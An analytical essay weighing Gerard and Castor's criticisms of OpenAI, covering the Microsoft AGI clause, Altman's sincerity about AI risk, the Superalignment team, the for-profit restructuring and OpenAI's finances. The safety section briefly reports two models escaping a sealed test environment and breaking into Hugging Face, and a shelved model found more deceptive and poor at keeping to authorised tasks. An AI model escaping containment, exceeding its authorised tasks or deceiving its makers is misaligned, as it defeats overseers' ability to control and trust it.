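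Gerard is right that Altman talks about AGI and safety like a salesman. But Altman so rarely specifies what would count as keeping his promises that it is difficult to show OpenAI can't keep them.

### The AGI clause

OpenAI needed a workable definition of AGI for its contract with Microsoft. The contract gave Microsoft rights only to technology that OpenAI built before achieving AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when that had happened. Declaring AGI would have denied Microsoft access to the most valuable technology, so OpenAI had a financial reason to declare it early.

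The software developer Simon Willison has traced the clause's history on his blog. In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had added a financial test. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, or about $100 billion. The figure came from the cap on investors' returns, so the test protected Microsoft until its investment could pay off in full. The test had little to do with intelligence, since a very profitable chatbot could pass and a machine that matched people at every job would fail if competition kept its price low.

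In October 2025 the companies gave the decision to an independent panel of experts, and in April 2026 they dropped the clause. Its history is some of the best evidence for Gerard's view that AGI is partly a business term. The AI Now Institute's *Generative AI Business Models* (2024) similarly describes AGI as a driver of investment and "a marketing and recruitment tool". Yet the original clause would have been a strange thing to invent for marketing, because it meant that Microsoft, the company's biggest backer, would lose its rights if the project succeeded. Either OpenAI's leaders thought they might succeed, or they agreed to a term they never expected to use.

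### Belief or marketing

Gerard regards Yudkowsky and his followers as cultists who sincerely fear AI, but he and Castor also treated talk of doom as a sales technique. In June 2023 they mocked Altman for telling a US Senate subcommittee that his product might endanger the human race. They paraphrased him as saying that the technology was so powerful that the government should give him "a regulatory moat", meaning licences for large providers such as OpenAI that would keep smaller rivals out. At about the same time, Altman was threatening to leave Europe over rules he disliked.

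Castor and Gerard contradicted themselves about whether Altman believed AI was dangerous. In June they called his doomerism "entirely vaporware", the industry's word for products that companies announce and never make. In November they called him "an AI doomer". Some people can be sincere and others fake, since an investor can exploit a fear that Yudkowsky honestly holds, but Altman can't have been both a believer and a complete fake. He could well have believed in the danger and also found it useful.

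As evidence of vaporware, Castor and Gerard cited a tweet in which Altman defined AI as software "we don't quite know how to build yet", especially software that makes people very excited or very nervous. The tweet is a quip about a word and is little evidence of what he feared. Their post also contains better evidence that his fears were sincere. Altman told the *New Yorker* in 2016 that he had stocked guns, gold and gas masks in case of disasters that included an AI "that attacks us". Castor and Gerard quoted this to make him look ridiculous, but he is unlikely to have bought gas masks to impress investors. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's founding, when he had no AI company to promote, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

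They also asked why anyone who believed this wouldn't shut OpenAI down. The founders originally reasoned that somebody else would build AGI anyway. That argument is convenient for the company, but it is consistent, and many people who fear AI accept it.

Castor and Gerard also dismissed the *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), a single sentence that ranks extinction by AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They traced it to a small circle of technology funders. The funding deserves attention, but the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who was not selling anything and had just left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers.

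Altman has become more soothing about AI, which suggests that fear is not his main sales technique. fasterplease, in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, reads Altman's 2025 essay as an attempt to persuade as well as inform. thezvi, who takes the danger of AI very seriously, complains in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman was trying to convince people that everything would be fine. Altman has since said he was wrong to make the technology seem "scary", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*. His emphasis seems to depend on whom he needs to win over. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) finds that many of his statements read like pitches, but allows that he may believe them. That is probably the fairest description of him, and it is milder than Gerard's.

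### The safety pledges

OpenAI's actions when safety costs money matter more than Altman's beliefs. Castor and Gerard predicted on 21 November 2023 that if Altman got a friendly board, OpenAI would become a regular technology company "focused on number going up", and nobody would take its word on safety seriously again.

The fate of the Superalignment team supports criticism of Altman's safety promises. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023 under Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike to find a way to control AI systems much smarter than people within four years. The company promised it 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. In May 2024, after ten months, Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled for computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar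 with the team, that it never received the promised share and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI had broken a measurable promise, although some of the work continued because the company moved the remaining researchers to other teams.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed environment during a security test, reached the open internet and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Riemer and Peter note that Hugging Face confirmed the break-in. Castor and Gerard wrote in 2023 that AI technology was "not within a million miles" of taking over the world. Breaking into one company's servers is still far from taking over the world, but it was a real rather than hypothetical case of models getting out of their makers' control.

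The escape also raises a problem for Altman's approach to safety. He told his interviewer in August that companies make AI safer by releasing it, reporting accidents and correcting mistakes, and he cited ChatGPT's billion users as proof. But these models escaped during an internal test, before any release. By October he was describing the containment of superhuman models as an unsolved problem.

Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reported on 15 September that Altman wanted safety, not business pressure, to determine how fast the company moved. OpenAI acted on this less than two weeks later by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due for release in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests,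 WSJ reports* (2026) attributes this explanation to the safety chief, Saachi Jain. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

OpenAI's decision not to release the model is the best evidence against Castor and Gerard's prediction, because a company that cared only about growth would have been tempted to release it anyway. The evidence isn't conclusive, since customers don't want a deceptive model, another public accident so soon after July would have been expensive, and OpenAI had a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on sale by November.

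On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The three reject this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates OpenAI's models, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

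Both sides could be partly right, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needs to know. The three also wrote that they feared the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If so, the messages did harm regardless of who was right about the rules, because OpenAI needs employees willing to report when a model like GPT-6.1 Astra isn't fit to release.

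## Investors, the nonprofit and the for-profit company

Castor and Gerard thought OpenAI's financial interests would determine its conduct. When Altman got his job back on 22 November 2023, they wrote that OpenAI was "now just another startup whose goal is to grow like a cancer". Two years later the company abolished the limit on what its investors could earn, much as Castor and Gerard had predicted, although a nonprofit still appoints its directors. Their forecasts about the business were less accurate. OpenAI found a huge number of customers for products they had said nobody wanted, but in the third quarter of 2026 it was still spending about two dollars for every dollar it took in.

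### The financial argument of 2023

Venture capitalists make money by selling their shares, usually when a startup lists on the stock market or a larger company buys it. In September 2023 Castor and Gerard wrote that they could see no such exit for investors in AI "beyond finding a greater fool", meaning a buyer who overpays in the hope of reselling. Crypto funds had been able to sell their tokens to the public through the exchange Coinbase, but AI startups had no tokens. Most of the startups Castor and Gerard had in mind did little more than send queries to OpenAI.

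They also wrote that "end users don't actually want AI-based products". Microsoft had added AI chat to its search engine, Bing, with almost no effect on the number of users, and most people encountered machine-written text in the form of spam. But in the same post they mention programmers who found using GitHub's Copilot easier than writing routine code by hand, so the claim was too broad even when they made it.

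In November they wrote about Microsoft, which they thought mainly wanted to rent out computing power on Azure, its cloud service. As long as there was demand for AI products, "whether or not they even work", somebody would have to pay for the computing. In their view, Microsoft would ideally have Altman return to a separate OpenAI, which would keep the money coming in and take the blame for anything that went wrong.

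This is hard to reconcile with what Castor and Gerard wrote about users. Nobody rents computers for long to run products without customers, unless investors are paying. Castor and Gerard probably thought investors were paying, in which case Microsoft would stop receiving rent when the bubble burst.

### From capped profits to ordinary shares

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors who wanted to end its capped-profit structure. Based on documents seen by *The New York Times*, The Peak reports that the money would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a for-profit enterprise within two years. In a headline listed in MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast Pivot to AI*, Gerard called the company a "cash incinerator" and the round its "lifeline".

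OpenAI published its plan that December. The commercial arm would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The corporation would run the business. The nonprofit would give up control in return for shares and spend the proceeds on charitable work in fields such as health care and education. Musk had already sued, and Fortune (2024) reported that he had asked a federal court to block the conversion while the case went on.

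OpenAI argued that its mission required the change. Maginative's *OpenAI Announces Plans to Restructure as Public Benefit Corporation* quotes the company's wish to "raise the necessary capital with conventional terms like others in this space". Axios' *Why OpenAI burns through billions* (2024) pointed out that Google, OpenAI's chief rival, made tens of billions of dollars in profit each year and had about $100 billion in cash, while OpenAI had to keep raising money. The capped-profit company had already attracted billions from Microsoft, but by 2024 OpenAI needed more than investors would supply on those terms.

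The plan also had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. Both supervise charities. A charity's property must keep serving its purpose, so either official could have sued if the nonprofit sold its control for too little or the new company abandoned the mission. Former employees and other charities urged them to step in. After talks with both offices, OpenAI backed down on 5 May 2025 and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025, *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*). It still intended to turn the commercial arm into a public benefit corporation and remove the caps.

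In spring 2025, SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion round in OpenAI, but it could reduce its share if OpenAI had not converted by the end of the year. OpenAI also needed Microsoft's consent to convert. Gerard titled an episode of 17 June 2025 "OpenAI needs its $40 billion funding deal. So it's threatening Microsoft!"

The companies and the two states settled the matter on 28 October 2025. The commercial arm became OpenAI Group PBC, which issues ordinary shares. According to *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit*, negotiations had taken 18 months, and investors can now earn unlimited returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* that Microsoft has 27%. Employees and other investors own the rest. The Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors.

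Under conditions set by the attorneys general, the directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests on questions of safety and security, and the Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model. In *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) wrote that the news at first looked like a total defeat for the conversion's opponents, but he counted several of these conditions as wins for them.

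### How much of the forecast came true

Castor and Gerard were right that investors would reshape the company. Their reasoning was also sound, since the 2024 investors made the conversion a condition of their investment. OpenAI now has conventional shares, and Nolan notes that its shareholders may have more say in how it is run.

Removing the caps matters most if OpenAI succeeds. Under the caps, an early investor who put in $10 million could take out up to $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get anything beyond that. Now the investor keeps the excess, and the Foundation got about a quarter of the company immediately in exchange for giving up its claim. Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, presented this as an advantage, saying that the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives" (Associated Press, 2025).

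Taylor has a point, because if OpenAI becomes just a large, successful company, the Foundation will probably be better off with its shares. Profits might never have exceeded the caps. But if OpenAI builds machines that do most of the world's work, the Foundation will have given away a fortune in exactly the case where the founders had wanted to protect the public. Gerard regards AGI as a sales pitch, so he ought to think that the nonprofit's claim to profits above the caps was worthless and that it did well to exchange it for shares.

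It is less clear that OpenAI is "just another startup". Unlike an ordinary startup, it has a charity that can dismiss its board and a committee with legal authority to stop a product on safety grounds. Castor and Gerard had not foreseen that public officials might stop OpenAI from ending the nonprofit's control altogether, as the attorneys general did.

Still, the nonprofit also had the power to dismiss Altman in 2023, and when it used that power, he was back within five days. The Foundation's power matters only if its directors are willing to defy the company's investors. At the time of the conversion, nearly all of those directors also sat on the company's board. Castor and Gerard could reasonably reply that these directors are unlikely to overrule themselves.

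In May 2026 the jury in *Musk v. Altman* rejected Musk's $150 billion claim within a couple of hours, according to PBS. It found that he had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Evidence at the trial showed that OpenAI had repeatedly told Musk about its for-profit plans, according to daily.dev's summary of a podcast by *The Verge*. The verdict removed a threat to OpenAI's new structure, though Musk has said he will appeal.

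### Whether people want it

Critics of OpenAI often conflate three claims: that nobody wants its products, that it can't make a profit, and that its investors can't get their money out. A company can have eager customers and still lose money on them, and its early investors can get rich even if it never makes a profit.

Castor and Gerard were wrong about demand, because venture capitalists' enthusiasm does not explain why so many people use ChatGPT every week. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, reports that ChatGPT had around 900 million weekly users by December 2025, and Altman was speaking of a billion by the following August.

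Gerard's later episodes are more about whether users will pay. He titled one in July 2025 "Only 3%* of US AI users are willing to pay a penny for it". That October he said ChatGPT's sales were flat, citing, among other sources, a Deutsche Bank warning that subscriptions in Europe had stopped growing. This is a better argument than the one from 2023, because demand for a free product doesn't prove that a business can charge enough to cover its costs. Most people use ChatGPT for free, and Sevilla and colleagues estimate that free users took up 40% to 50% of the computing power OpenAI used to run its models.

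But sales then grew. OpenAI took in about $13.1 billion in 2025, and in March 2026 it put its revenue at $2 billion a month. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, 2026) reports revenue of $10 billion for the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Ed Zitron's newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, attributes $862 million of the 2025 revenue to SoftBank, one of OpenAI's own investors. That is an uncomfortable amount, but it is less than 7% of the total.

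Growth may have slowed since then. In December 2026 Fortune, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI says it is "rapidly growing". A widely reported $70 billion figure from September was misleading because, according to Axios, it had been adjusted to count sales through partners in full. Gerard could fairly cite the two flat months as a warning, although annual sales of about $50 billion are evidence of demand for OpenAI's products.

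### Whether it can make a profit

Gerard's claim that OpenAI burns money is better supported. Its net loss for 2025 was $38.5 billion, nearly three times its revenue, although its spending exceeded its earnings by far less than that. Investors in the old structure held rights that they could convert into a share of the company. Those rights gained value as OpenAI's valuation rose, and accountants had to record the increase as a loss even though no cash changed hands.

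Sevilla and colleagues note that this revaluation reportedly made up half of the net loss in the first half of 2025. It probably made up at least as much over the full year. They estimate that OpenAI spent $8.8 billion running its models and $15 billion on research and development, together about $11 billion more than its revenue. Marketing, administration and payments to Microsoft would add billions more, but not enough to reach $38.5 billion.

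Altman responds to such figures by saying that each model earns back its development cost, and that OpenAI loses money only because it is already paying for the next, more expensive model. If he is right, OpenAI could become profitable by slowing down. Sevilla and colleagues tested his claim on GPT-5, OpenAI's main model from August to December 2025. OpenAI's finances aren't available for individual models, so the researchers counted everything the company sold in those four months.

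Revenue was about $6 billion and the computing power to serve customers cost about $4 billion, leaving a gross profit of $2 billion, or around 30% of revenue. Software companies typically keep 60% to 80%. Staff, marketing and administration used up nearly all of the $2 billion, and OpenAI also owed Microsoft about a fifth of its revenue. Even before those costs, the gross profit was well below the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI had spent on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's release. At $500 million of gross profit a month, recouping that sum would have taken ten months, and GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model for only four.

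Sevilla and colleagues admit that the choice of four months is arbitrary. Some of the $5 billion went on work that later models will also use, while some of the research behind GPT-5 took place before April and isn't in the total. Epoch AI has commercial relationships with AI companies, including OpenAI, but its result contradicts Altman's claim, so the analysis seems unlikely to be biased in his favour.

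Sevilla and colleagues leave open the possibility that the business could become profitable. They compare a leading model to equipment that wears out quickly, because a competitor soon offers something better. Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook GPT-5 within three months. A model that stayed ahead for longer could pay for itself, and advertising might bring in $2 billion to $15 billion a year even without new users. For comparison, Uber lost $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year.

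The more recent figures don't yet show OpenAI following Uber. The Next Web reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than the quarter's revenue. In February, The Decoder's *OpenAI's up to $110 billion raise lines up almost exactly* (2026) noted that OpenAI had just raised its cash-burn forecast by $111 billion. Losses widened even though sales nearly tripled in a year. Gerard was right to doubt that popularity would be enough to make OpenAI profitable, though he hasn't shown that it can never make a profit.

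### Microsoft and the other suppliers

Microsoft did want to rent out computers. Tom's Hardware reports that Microsoft's first investment, in 2019, made it OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Much of the money Microsoft invested therefore came back as payment for Azure. In the October 2025 settlement, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

But Castor and Gerard wrote as though rent was all Microsoft wanted. The 2019 deal also gave Microsoft the right to sell OpenAI's models, and in 2025 it negotiated access to the technology until 2032. A company interested only in renting out machines would have had little use for either. When the two companies loosened their partnership in April 2026, Gerard gave his episode the tagline "so long, suckers", although Microsoft's 27% of OpenAI had been worth $135 billion on paper at the time of the settlement, about ten times the $13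 billion it had pledged.

The argument about computing power now applies more widely. Amazon, which rents out servers, and Nvidia, which makes the chips, joined SoftBank as the main investors in OpenAI's 2026 round. Amazon and Nvidia can each expect to get some of their investment back as sales. Gerard joked that the arrangement was "not circular! More of a Moebius strip". Circular deals like this make it harder to tell how much outsiders think OpenAI is worth, because a supplier may accept a high share price to win an order.

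In that episode's title, Gerard also dismissed the $110 billion round as "$25b and some promises". He was broadly right about the promises. By the end of March the total had grown to $122 billion, at a valuation of $852 billion, and The Information stressed that these were commitments and "not necessarily cash". Amazon was paying $15 billion of its $50 billion immediately, and SoftBank was to pay $30 billion in three parts by October. If those parts were equal, their first payments add up to Gerard's $25 billion.

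In April 2025 Gerard was also sceptical of the SoftBank round, and joked that the $40 billion was "maybe $30 billion, probably". Where's Your Ed At pointed out at the time that OpenAI had received only $10 billion of it. But SoftBank later paid the money it had promised, as eWeek reported in *SoftBank Completes $40B OpenAI Deal After Months of Buildup*.

### Whether investors can get out

Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024, $300 billion in 2025 (Ghaffary, *OpenAI finalizes $40 billion funding at $300 billion value*), and $852 billion in March 2026. Anyone who bought in 2024 has made a large gain if they can find a buyer for their shares, which Gerard doubts. In March 2026 he summed up the prospects for stock-market listings by OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX as "venture capital discovers there's no exit". Two weeks later he wrote that nobody wanted OpenAI's shares on the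 secondary market, where existing shareholders sell to new ones.

"Nobody" is an exaggeration, but demand for OpenAI shares was weak. daily.dev reports five sellers for every buyer. A Bloomberg report that Gerard cites says demand was falling for OpenAI and high for Anthropic. This doesn't support the 2023 claim, which was about AI investors in general, because the buyers still wanted to invest in AI but preferred another company.

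A stock-market listing would be the obvious way for investors to sell their shares. PBS reported after the Musk verdict that OpenAI was planning to go public very soon. Earlier that month Gerard had suggested that it might not list in 2026, adding that "your pension fund will pay if it does". Many pension savers own funds that automatically buy shares in the largest listed companies, so in his telling they would be the greater fools who buy OpenAI's overpriced shares.

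This makes the no-exit claim difficult to refute, because it treats a failure to list as proof that there is no exit and the buyers in a successful listing as fools. Whether those buyers are fools depends on whether OpenAI eventually earns enough to justify the price they paid. If it doesn't, the early investors will have exited at the public's expense.

Amazon's investment gives OpenAI another reason to go public. The Decoder reports that the remaining $35 billion depends on OpenAI either going public or achieving AGI. According to daily.dev, SoftBank has committed about $64.6 billion for roughly 13% of OpenAI, has total debts of around $135 billion, and was seeking to borrow another $10 billion against its OpenAI shares. The interest rate of nearly 8% reflects how hard it would be for a lender to sell the shares. Gerard titled an August 2025 episode "SoftBank needs OpenAI to stay alive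 — no matter what", and the loans have made that more true since.
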